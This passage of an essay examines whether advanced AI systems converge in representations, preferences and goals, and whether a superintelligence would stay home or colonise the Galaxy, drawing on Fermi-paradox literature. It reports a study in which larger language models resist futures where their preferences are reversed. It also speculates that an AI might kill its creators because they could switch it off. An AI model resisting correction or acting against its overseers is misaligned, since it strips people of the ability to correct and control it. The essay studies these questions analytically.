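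The derivation assumes that each kind of sensor gives every event a distinct record. Real sensors don't do this. A camera, for example, doesn't record the sound of thunder. Huh and colleagues give the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of something easy to write but hard to photograph. They also limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, much as Yampolskiy made an exception for narrow systems adapted to different environments.

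### How much of the map agrees

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can make two networks look alike. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most popular measures for comparing whole representations, scores how well all the similarities between inputs in one network match those in the other. When representations have many dimensions and the test has few inputs, even unrelated networks get a CKA score well above zero. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers give more chances of a close match by luck.

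They corrected for this by shuffling the data so that captions no longer matched their images, repeating the procedure many times, and counting only the similarity above what shuffled data would usually produce. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

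However, which items count as near depends on how many are on the map. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, and the language model's may be a caption that names the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest items fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both used text, or both used images, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in larger collections. So models of the same kind organise fine detail consistently with one another, but differently from models of the other kind. Longer captions narrowed the gap only until they reached 100 to 250 words.

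When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, the agreement held steady as the collection grew. Language and vision models therefore do share broad categories, as the researchers say one would expect from overlapping internet data.

The convergence claim holds only if models keep becoming more alike as they become more capable, and the newer evidence for this is also weaker. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. Recent models that did better on reasoning and knowledge tests aligned less closely with vision models than the earlier trend predicted, and their alignment seemed to level off. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by text prediction or common-sense questions.

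Two later papers dispute how much models' whole maps agree. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the inputs on each map using links with the smallest possible total length. More capable models agreed more on which inputs were directly linked, even after the correction for chance. When the links also had to have similar lengths, agreement fell and its upward trend with capability flattened.

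*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the links add little to the neighbour test. The paper also weakens the case against agreement across the whole map. In one family of language models, correcting the best match over all layers changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but the upward trend survived when every comparison used the middle or last layer. Shi and colleagues therefore consider global convergence an open question.

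They also attribute the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. The collapse is still a difficulty for the strongest form of the hypothesis, because identical maps would agree at every scale.

Distances might not match even if two networks learned the same facts. Shi and colleagues proved this for a simplified case in which two networks learn from the same source with different objectives. With enough data, the order of all distances is the same in both networks, but the distances themselves differ. One network might place a wolf 1 unit from a dog, a cat 2 units away and a lorry 3, while the other places them at 1, 1.8 and 2.4. Several of the paper's predictions were contradicted by experiments on trained networks that didn't meet the proofs' assumptions, so ordinary models may not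 differ in this way. If they do, their beliefs could be much more alike than their designs.

Networks can also be alike because they share a limitation. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. On inputs like those in their training data, the strong models had closely aligned representations. On very different structures, nearly all the models produced representations that held little information, which was the main reason they were alike.

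A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), adds that similarity scores cannot show what a representation is about. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, two networks may group the same pictures because both respond to cows or because both respond to grass. To find out which, researchers would have to give the networks a task where the difference matters, such as finding a cow on a beach.

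### Whether models prefer the same things

Two systems that represent the world identically could still have different final goals, so the convergence of goals needs separate evidence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, assigning every outcome a number for how much the model values it.

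They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted utility functions better. Circular preferences, in which a model picks *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, fell below 1 per cent in the largest. Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues call this trend "utility convergence" and suspect it comes from training on overlapping data.

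Some of the increase could come from better measurement, because random answers make any two models look less alike. Suppose the true utilities of two models have a correlation of 0.8. If half of the variation in each set of measurements is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If only 5 per cent is noise, it will be 0.76. A rise from 0.4 to 0.76 would then look like convergence even though the models' preferences had not changed. Distinguishing real convergence from better measurement would require estimating the noise in each model's measured utilities and correcting for it.

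The same study bears on convergence in means. The models' utilities correlated moderately with how much non-coercive power an outcome would give an AI. This correlation did not change with model size, and larger models were generally more opposed to coercive power, although they might be expected to favour power more if capable agents tend to value it. Larger models were also less willing to accept futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as Bostrom's argument about protecting goals would predict. However, these results are based on models' answers to questions, and developers deliberately train models to avoid answers that sound threatening.

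Later work confirms that the choices are orderly but casts doubt on what they mean. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, but the paper argues that these preferences do not become incentives that guide what the models do. Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer connection between preferences and behaviour. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time, although this does not show that they would work towards a goal.

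Consistency may also depend on the form of the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to quantify a person's preferences. If someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, swapping the clock for the lamp should be worth $20 to them. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. The models were judging what somebody else wanted, so the result doesn't directly contradict the earlier ones, but it is a reason to be careful about treating a neat ranking as a complete set of values.

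Even perfectly stable rankings would not show that models are becoming alike, because two models can each rank outcomes consistently but in opposite orders. Developers can also change a model's rankings. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations not in the training examples. If training can change a model's preferences this easily, agreement among models may mostly reflect how their developers trained them.

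### Whether they write the same things

The similarity is most visible in what models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to score how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Each pair of different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

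The study's main illustration was a chart in which metaphors about time formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the answers with several methods, including labeling what each answer compared time to, and the results of every method contradicted this description.

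Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised the baseline. Random pairs of answers from the original study scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of these pairs responded to different requests. Two poems about autumn will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported similarity to answering the same request, but they say some effect remains and do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. A better baseline would be answers to the same requests from people who had not seen each other's work.

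Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so at least part of the sameness is a default that users can change. Similar answers are weak evidence of shared beliefs and even weaker evidence of shared goals, since two writers who both compare time to a river can want different things.

### Inherited agreement and a cleaner test

The main confound in all this evidence is that the models are made in similar ways. Large language models learn from many of the same web pages and books, and most use the same basic architecture, the transformer. Developers then adjust them with ratings from people who reward similar kinds of answer, and some models learn from text that other models wrote. Models might therefore give the same answers without having discovered anything independently.

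Architecture alone can produce high similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The models had a CKA similarity of 0.864 before training, when their parameters were still random, and 0.612 after training. CKA can be high for unrelated networks, so the untrained models may have had nothing meaningful in common. But we can't conclude from a score of 0.612 that training made the models more alike, because their score was higher before training.

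*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that completely independent training data are impossible to obtain at the scale of today's largest models. It argues that comparing vision with language reduces this problem, because pictures and text overlap little directly. That helps, but people choose what to photograph and write about, so both kinds of data reflect human interests as well as the world.

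An experiment can at least control the overlap. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits a dataset into two parts that share a chosen amount of material, and also splits up the tasks, so that researchers can see how each kind of overlap affects the similarity between models. But both parts still come from one collection, with whatever slant its makers gave it.

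A cleaner test would train groups of models on separate sources. One group might learn from human writing, and another from instruments that record weather, animal sounds and the night sky without anyone choosing the interesting parts. The groups would use different architectures and training objectives, and each would include models ranging from weak to very capable. Researchers would test them on events that both groups could observe, including some unlike anything in either training set, and compare the scores with those of untrained networks.

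Suppose weak models score 0.1 above that baseline with separate data and 0.3 with shared data, while strong models score 0.6 with shared data. If strong models still score 0.1 with separate data, their extra similarity depends on shared data. If they score 0.4, greater ability is making models more alike even without shared data, which would be good evidence that their beliefs are converging.

Even a score of 1 would not show convergence in final goals, since machines like Counter and Keeper can agree on every fact and still have different goals. Testing for convergence in goals would require agents that start with different goals and are not continually trained back towards them. If more capable agents moved towards the same goal while weaker ones did not, convergence would look much more likely in practice, though the orthogonality thesis would still hold as a claim about what is possible.

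Models trained on human text cannot represent minds that arose elsewhere. Agreement among a hundred such models is closer to one observation than to a hundred, because they all learned from the writing of one species. Disagreement among them would not refute Yampolskiy's argument either, because it concerns machines at the upper limit of intelligence, which no current system has reached.

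## The case that a superintelligence stays home and goes unseen

We can infer little from current AI systems about what a machine from another planet would want, so the claim that a superintelligence would not explore has to rest on more general reasoning about why anyone explores. In *The Superintelligent Loner* (2015), Kevin Hand, a planetary scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argues that most human reasons for exploring would not apply to a superintelligence.

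### A machine with no reason to travel

Hand says that people explore to find resources, to gain freedom and out of curiosity. He thinks a machine would largely satisfy its curiosity and its need for freedom while becoming superintelligent, so only the need for resources could still drive it outwards. It might not have to go far for them, because the matter and energy around one star should eventually be enough for any calculation or simulation. Living things also need resources to reproduce, but a machine that can repair itself indefinitely doesn't need offspring.

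A superintelligence would still have some curiosity, since it might want to check its simulations against the real world. Hand argues that it could run experiments without founding colonies. If it had a theory about black holes, it could send a fleet of robots into one, much as NASA sends probes to other planets without planning to settle them. He adds that the people who advanced human knowledge have rarely been the ones who explored new territory, and that Darwin is perhaps the only true exception.

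Hand concedes that a machine would eventually have to move to survive, because stars like the Sun become uninhabitable after several billion years. It could choose an M-dwarf, a small, dim star that burns its fuel slowly enough to shine for trillions of years. The nearest, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away, a trip of 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light. After that move, Hand sees no compelling reason for it to go anywhere else.

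The essay mentions neither a singleton nor convergence, but its argument about freedom works best if each star has only one machine. People have crossed oceans to escape kings and churches, but a machine that nobody can command has nothing to escape. If there were several rival machines, one might still want to get away from the others. An explanation of the silent sky also needs a reason why all such machines would settle into the same habits. Hand suggests none, and says only that this may be their common fate.

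His concessions also allow more travel than the picture of a loner suggests. The nearest known black hole is more than 1,500 light-years from Earth, so robots travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take over 15,000 years to reach it. A machine that has relocated once already knows how to build a starship, and it has left behind an abandoned planetary system for others to find.

### Without the drives that evolution gave us

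The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio expect machines to develop without the natural selection that shaped every creature on Earth. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue that such machines therefore need not be aggressive or expansionist, and might lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years.

Rees and Livio think that any aliens we detect will probably be machines, because biological intelligence may be a brief phase and machines could last far longer. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to quantify this with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the average lifetime of a civilisation. He ran it at least 100,000 times with values drawn at random from wide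 ranges. In his main scenario, the Galaxy's detectable intelligence was mainly artificial in 48 per cent of runs and biological in 16 per cent, and there was none in the rest. But he gave artificial intelligences a median lifetime of a million years and biological ones only a thousand. He also counted the Galaxy as artificial whenever both kinds were present, because he assumed that machines spread faster, which anyone who thinks machines stay home would dispute.

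A machine with no evolved urge to expand could still settle other stars because their energy would help it achieve its goals, whatever they were. Selection could also return if machines copy themselves imperfectly and some variants spread faster, because those variants will become common. Rees and Livio's argument is therefore strongest if a single agency controls all copying, though they don't discuss singletons.

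One objection, raised on LessWrong in *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, is that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would be unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. Rees and Livio say only that machines overtake their creators, not that they kill them. Even a machine that did kill its creators might have done so because they could switch it off. That reason doesn't apply to an empty planet, though it might well apply to one where someone else could build a rival.

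The astrophysicists Rees and Livio also say that we won't be able to understand the machines' motives. If so, we can't predict that the machines will be quiet either. Rees and Livio recommend looking for huge structures that collect a star's light.

### How much another star is worth

A machine with ordinary goals might stop expanding because more resources would bring it little benefit. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that this may happen to old societies and superintelligent machines in general. By his strict definition, returns diminish only if the benefit from *x* units of resources eventually grows more slowly than every root of *x*, even the hundredth root. The logarithm of *x* meets this test. He cites research that found people's well-being rose with the logarithm of their income, and other research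 that found wealthy nations gained very little well-being from using more resources.

He also expects evolution to favour cooperation more strongly as societies grow rich, because those who have plenty lose little by sharing. A cooperative society would want a good reason before it did anything as disruptive as rebuilding a galaxy. Cooperative machines could also share what they had learned, so none would need to explore places that another had already visited.

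However, if benefit grows with the logarithm of resources, it never stops growing, and each tenfold increase in resources adds as much as the one before. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of power and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26, so using the Sun's whole output would take about 13 tenfold increases. Going from the Sun to a hundred billion similar stars would take another 11. The rest of the Galaxy would therefore add almost as much benefit as the Sun did.

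Any single extra star would add next to nothing, but that would be reason enough to stay home only if the machine had to spend resources on reaching each one separately. With self-replicating probes, it spends them only on the first. Vallstrom himself calculates that probes starting near the centre of the Galaxy could colonise all of it in about 500,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light. His conclusion requires either that the benefit of expansion is limited or that its disadvantages keep growing, such as harm to others that a cooperative machine would care about.

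Safety is one benefit of expansion that has a ceiling. If each outpost independently has a 90 per cent chance of surviving some danger, the chance that at least one survives is 90 per cent with one outpost, 99 per cent with two and 99.9 per cent with three. In general, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* outposts that each survive with probability *p*. A machine whose only goal was survival might therefore stop after a few outposts, but it would have good reason to found those.

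Vallstrom's evidence comes from humans, who can eat only so many meals a day, and there is no particular reason to expect a machine's goals to be limited in the same way. He also infers from the silent sky, for instance, that old societies probably don't build galaxy-sized civilisations. That is reasonable if such societies exist, but because he has already used the silence to reach his conclusions, it can't also be independent evidence for his explanation of it.

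### Moving inward and giving up prestige

The futurist John Smart proposed in 2012 that advanced civilisations go inward instead of outward. His transcension hypothesis, summarised in Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), predicts that they move towards ever denser and more efficient computation. In Smart's account, the process ends in something like a black hole, so that a civilisation effectively leaves the universe we can see. A preprint, *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), also uses a form of transcension to explain why we have not detected advanced civilisations.

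The speed of light is a reason to keep a machine compact. If each step of a calculation has to wait for a signal from the far side of the machine, a machine one metre wide can take about 300 billion steps in the time that one as wide as the Earth's orbit takes one.

Distance matters very little for many calculations. A machine testing a trillion possible drugs, for example, can divide them among a trillion computers that hardly need to communicate. A compact machine may also need more matter and energy than its own star can supply, and it still has to get rid of its waste heat. Smart claims that *all* sufficiently advanced civilisations go inward, and so converge on the same means, but having a fast central computer seems compatible with having a great many distant ones.

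According to Ivliev, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argues in a 2026 article that civilisations will become too complex for people to manage and will hand more of their largest decisions to AI. If the main motives for spreading through the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will find the project unattractive. The AI does not have to seize power to prevent expansion, provided people follow its advice, so Popov's idea resembles the version of Bostrom's strong convergence hypothesis in which a superintelligence persuades governments not to colonise.

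The Apollo programme fits Popov's view of prestige. The United States went to the Moon largely to beat the Soviet Union. It made its last landing in 1972, three years after winning the race, and nobody walked there again for more than half a century. But an AI can call a prestige project irrational only if its users don't want prestige. If they want it, a good adviser will tell them how to get it cheaply. Ivliev accepts Popov's view of prestige but replies that a rational AI would still send out a few quiet probes as backups.

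Counter, an imaginary machine whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible, shows how much these arguments differ. Hand's claim that one star is enough doesn't apply to it, because its calculation never ends. It never had the evolved drives that Rees and Livio think machines will lack. Vallstrom's diminishing returns don't affect it, since the millionth star would add about as many digits as the first. It also has no interest in the prestige that Popov expects AI to reject. Smart's argument might give it a reason to build compact computers, but not to leave the other stars alone.

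### Waiting for a colder universe

A machine like Counter might nevertheless have a reason to do nothing for now. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that old civilisations are sleeping through the present era because the universe is still too warm for efficient computing. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer counterpart of hibernation.

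The argument starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics about erasing information. To reset a memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1, a computer has to release at least

*kT* ln 2

of energy as heat. Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat, in kelvins above absolute zero, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving the temperature halves the minimum cost. Space is now at about 2.7 K, the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the early universe. As the universe expands this radiation cools, until after about 1.4 trillion years it reaches a floor that the expansion itself sets.

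| Surroundings | Temperature | Minimum energy to erase one bit |
|---|---|---|
| A warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| Space today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J |
| Space in about 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J |

By this reckoning, a joule saved until the end can power 10^30 times as many erasures as a joule spent today. Sandberg and colleagues point out that converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe now. They expect a smaller gain in practice. At about 10⁻⁸ K, which space will reach in some 270 billion years, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors, so further cooling helps less. Waiting until then would still multiply the number of erasures by about 270 million.

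A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, which means keeping its intermediate results and then running the calculation backwards to clear them. But every computer makes some errors, and correcting an error is irreversible, so even the most careful civilisation could make only a limited number of corrections. A machine could pause itself during the wait and experience no time passing.

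Sandberg and colleagues suppose that these civilisations matured long before us, spread over a large volume rather than staying at home, and only then went to sleep to save the resources they had gained. While asleep, they must be able to hold their territory and remain almost invisible. They must also have solved their coordination problems, since a few impatient members could otherwise start using the resources early, and the paper treats them as singletons in Bostrom's sense. It accepts that some civilisations might simply wait at home, but these would not explain the silent sky, because they would do nothing to stop an impatient neighbour from filling it.

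Sandberg and colleagues doubt that all civilisations would independently choose to wait. They suggest that an old civilisation could enforce waiting throughout its territory, and that we might be living inside such a territory. The civilisation would also protect its useful matter, so astronomers should find that processes that waste such matter are weaker than expected. For example, it might stop the heaviest stars from forming, because some of their matter ends up in black holes.

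### Whether waiting pays

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a civilisation has no need to wait. Charles Bennett helped found the physics of computation, and Hanson is the economist who debated Yudkowsky. They accept Landauer's principle but reject what they see as a hidden assumption in the argument, that a computer can send its unwanted disorder only into the background radiation of space.

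Physicists measure disorder as entropy. What a computer spends when it erases a bit is negentropy, the gap between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The number of erasures a system can support is

(*S*max − *S*) / (*k* ln 2)

where *S* is its present entropy and *S*max is the maximum. The temperature of space does not appear in the formula.

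Suppose a civilisation has two equal blocks of metal, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K. It can run an engine on the heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one, use the engine to erase bits, and move the entropy from those bits into the cold block. When both blocks reach 250 K, their combined entropy has risen by about 0.45*C*, enough for about 0.64*C*/*k* erasures, where *C* is the heat capacity of each block and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The blocks still hold all the energy they started with, so the civilisation has lost nothing it could have used in a colder future.

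The universe is full of such differences, for instance between hot stars and cold planets. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. A leftover store of heat at 300 K then supports roughly ten times as many erasures if the civilisation waits for its surroundings to cool from 3 K to 0.3 K before using it.

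Even then, a civilisation with spare matter could build a large empty box and trap some of today's background radiation inside. As the universe outside cooled, the civilisation could use the temperature difference between the box and its other stores. Falling temperatures would therefore give it an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, even matter with no other use.

Bennett and colleagues had to build their own model because the original paper didn't specify one in enough detail, though Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the argument fairly. They warn that their model leaves out features of the real universe, some of which might undermine both sides' arguments. Still, their reply removes the main reason for sleeping now, because the physics of erasing bits gives a computing civilisation more to do at present. A civilisation might still wait for some other reason.

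### When a colony becomes a rival

By definition, a singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy, but this power weakens with distance, which gives it a reason to stay at home that is missing from Hand's essay. Suppose it founds a branch 100 light-years away, and the branch rebels. The news takes 100 years to reach home, and a fleet that leaves at once at a tenth of the speed of light needs another 1,000 years to arrive. If the branch's industry doubles every 50 years, it will have grown about four million-fold by then. Even a branch at Proxima Centauri would have 46 years to prepare. Stationing guards there would not solve the problem, since they would be just as far from home.

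A ruler who cared more about supremacy than about extra resources might therefore forbid colonies. The best reply is that the ruler could send only colonies that will never want to rebel. Sandberg and colleagues think that decisions made before launch could hold after the colonies lose contact with one another, especially if the decisions are self-enforcing. The ruler would presumably use the method that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe for preserving a regime's values, which is to keep many copies of the goals and check them regularly for damage.

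A branch can protect its goals from random errors by storing several copies and comparing them. Suppose the goals fill a file of a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a century. A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors per century. With five copies, the branch can compare them every century and restore each bit to the value that most copies hold. A bit is then lost only if at least three of its five copies flip in the same century, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. Across the whole file, the branch should expect one lost bit every 10 billion years. Nine copies would make losses almost a hundred billion times rarer.

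This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. An intruder or a fault in the program that compares the copies could damage all of them together. But simple decay of the stored goals is a weak reason for a singleton to fear its colonies.

A more serious problem arises when the goal refers to the singleton itself. If a singleton wants its own supremacy, it should fear a branch with a perfect copy of that goal, because the branch will want supremacy for itself. The singleton could name itself in the goal, so that the branch served the machine at the original star, but the branch would then need a way to tell real orders from forged ones. A singleton like Counter has much less to worry about, since it would lose few digits if a branch with the same goal rebelled, unless the rebellion led to a war.

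Even a branch with a faithful copy of the text might come to interpret it differently from the founder, and so act differently. If the branch improves its own design, it also has to make sure the new design still follows the text. The founder could ban improvements, but a branch that kept its launch design might lose to the first outside intelligence it met.

The danger also depends on distance. It is greatest from colonies around other stars in the singleton's own galaxy, which are too far away to control but close enough to attack it. A colony a few light-hours away is easy to watch. Colonies in very remote galaxies would eventually become harmless, because the expansion of the universe will carry them permanently out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that typical galaxy clusters will become isolated in about 120 billion years.

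Staying home is also risky, because a planet that the singleton leaves alone might produce a rival civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues make a similar point about civilisations that wait at home while others may be expanding. A cautious singleton could compromise by sending scouts that can observe and report but cannot build anything or copy themselves. These scouts would be poorly equipped to rebel, but another civilisation might find one.

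## The case that a superintelligence spreads or can be seen anyway

A superintelligence that never leaves its star gives up nearly all the matter and energy within its reach and remains vulnerable to any disaster there. If instrumental convergence holds, spreading would serve most goals better. Counter, the pi-calculating machine, could multiply its output by about a hundred billion if it used every star in the Galaxy. Even Keeper, whose goal is to keep land undisturbed, has a reason to send guards to other planets before a machine like Counter dismantles them.

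Safety is another reason to spread. A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could wreck everything around one star, but it would spare most outposts elsewhere in the Galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, add reasons that involve other agents. A group that wants to escape its rulers could head for galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe would soon put it beyond pursuit. The rulers' best defence would be to get there first, with "police probes" that leave the resources alone and only stop others from taking them. The same reasoning applies between civilisations, since each would have to worry that another might expand, even if all were content to leave the universe empty.

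A singleton that fears rebels could keep everyone at home or send policing probes everywhere. The choice depends on whether it trusts its own probes more than it trusts whoever might arrive if it sent none.

### Hart and Tipler

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He argued against four kinds of alternative explanation and concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy.

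Hart's calculations suggest that interstellar travel is feasible, so its difficulty may not explain why we see no visitors from other civilisations. He calculated that a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light and stop again if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, assuming it turned a third of the fuel's energy into motion. Other civilisations would also have had time to reach us unless they set out within the last two million years. If we settled the hundred nearest stars at that speed and each colony sent out its own expeditions, we would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each stop lasted as long as a voyage. The Galaxy is about 5,000 times older than two million years, so such a recent start would be a remarkable coincidence. Visitors may have come and left, but that would not explain why no others came and stayed.

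The no-exploration claim falls under the remaining alternative, that extraterrestrials could come here but don't want to. Such an explanation has to hold for every civilisation at every time. Hart imagined a people on a planet of the star Vega who cared only for spiritual contemplation. That might explain why they stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but they might have changed by 599,000 BC. It also wouldn't explain why the inhabitants of Altair stayed at home.

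A lasting singleton answers the part of this objection about change over time. If one agency keeps its goals fixed for a million years, the Vegans of 599,000 BC will want what their ancestors wanted. But a singleton at Vega has no influence over Altair unless it goes there. If a thousand civilisations each had a 99 per cent chance of staying at home forever, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stay is about 1 in 23,000. That chance is much higher if they all have the same reason to stay, so the answer to the rest of the objection depends entirely on the convergence claim.

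In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with self-replicating probes. A civilisation would have to pay only for enough probes to be sure that one copies itself, he says in a passage quoted on the website Centauri Dreams (2026). He allowed 300 million years for filling the Galaxy, which implies an average speed of about 100 kilometres per second, only six times the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft. But a probe at that speed would have to keep working for more than 12,000 years to reach the nearest star.

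The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that advanced civilisations would regard unrestrained replicators as a dangerous infection and might refuse to build them. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Tipler objected to holding intelligent machines back. He argued that humans are also intelligent machines, made of organic molecules, so an intelligent machine made of metal would be a person too. This argument is about how to treat machines and doesn't show that a singleton couldn't restrain them.

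Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down the replicators. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites later modelling by Duncan Forgan in which such predators generally made little difference to the number of probes. Other critics proposed patchy spreading instead of a steady wave, with some colonies stopping and whole regions staying empty. Kipping thinks this is more plausible for living settlers, who need pleasant planets, than for machines.

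In 1982 the American Institute of Physics published a more general reply to Tipler. Its writer thought we were no better placed to theorise about alien societies than Aristotle was to theorise about physics. That is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that the machines will not spread.

### The cost of reaching other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg, who later helped to propose the aestivation hypothesis, asked how far an expanding civilisation could spread. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that exists in nature and automate any task that a person can perform. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. On that basis, they thought a self-copying payload of 30 grams was reasonable. They also did the calculations for a payload of 500 tonnes, the mass given in a detailed 1980 design.

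The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate solar collectors around a star. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use part of the power to throw material into space, where other machines would turn it into more collectors. The new collectors would send power back to speed up the mining. Even if each batch took five years to process, the machines would use up Mercury in about 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

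Launchers powered by the swarm would fire the probes directly at their target galaxies. The probes would carry rockets only for stopping, and the type of rocket limits how fast they can travel.

| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
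| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times are for a swarm that puts its whole output into the launches. With the 500-tonne payload, they rise to between about 900 and 11,000 years, still very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated how many galaxies could have sent probes that reached us by now. The number is about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed. An explanation that relies on shared motives has to cover all of those galaxies as well as our own, which Armstrong and Sandberg think may be hard to believe.

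Their scheme also weakens the worry that expansion would favour the greediest colonies. In Hanson's race to colonise space, colonies make many short hops, so selection has many generations to act. A probe that flies straight to its target is only two or three generations from home, so copying errors and competition have much less chance to change its goals. But it would be out of practical contact for millions of years or more, and it could still rewrite itself after it landed.

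The weakest parts of the design, by their own account, are the rockets' efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. At these speeds a single grain can destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

*R* = exp(*dAρ*)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies at 99 per cent of light speed, *R* is about 31. Because *ρ* is in the exponent, ten times as many grains would raise it to 31 multiplied by itself ten times, or several hundred trillion. The slower probes do much better, since only larger grains can destroy them. They need fewer than two launches per galaxy on the original estimate and would need at most about a thousand with ten times the grains.

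Kipping asks how rare such launches would have to be for most of the universe to remain untouched. His model leaves out motives and assumes that waves of some self-spreading technology start at random, move at a fixed speed and never stop, and that any galaxy they reach stops producing observers like us. A galaxy escapes with probability e^(−*X*), where *X* is the expected number of waves that have started in it or reached it by now. Half of all galaxies escape if *X* is 0.69, but fewer than one in a thousand do if *X* is 7.

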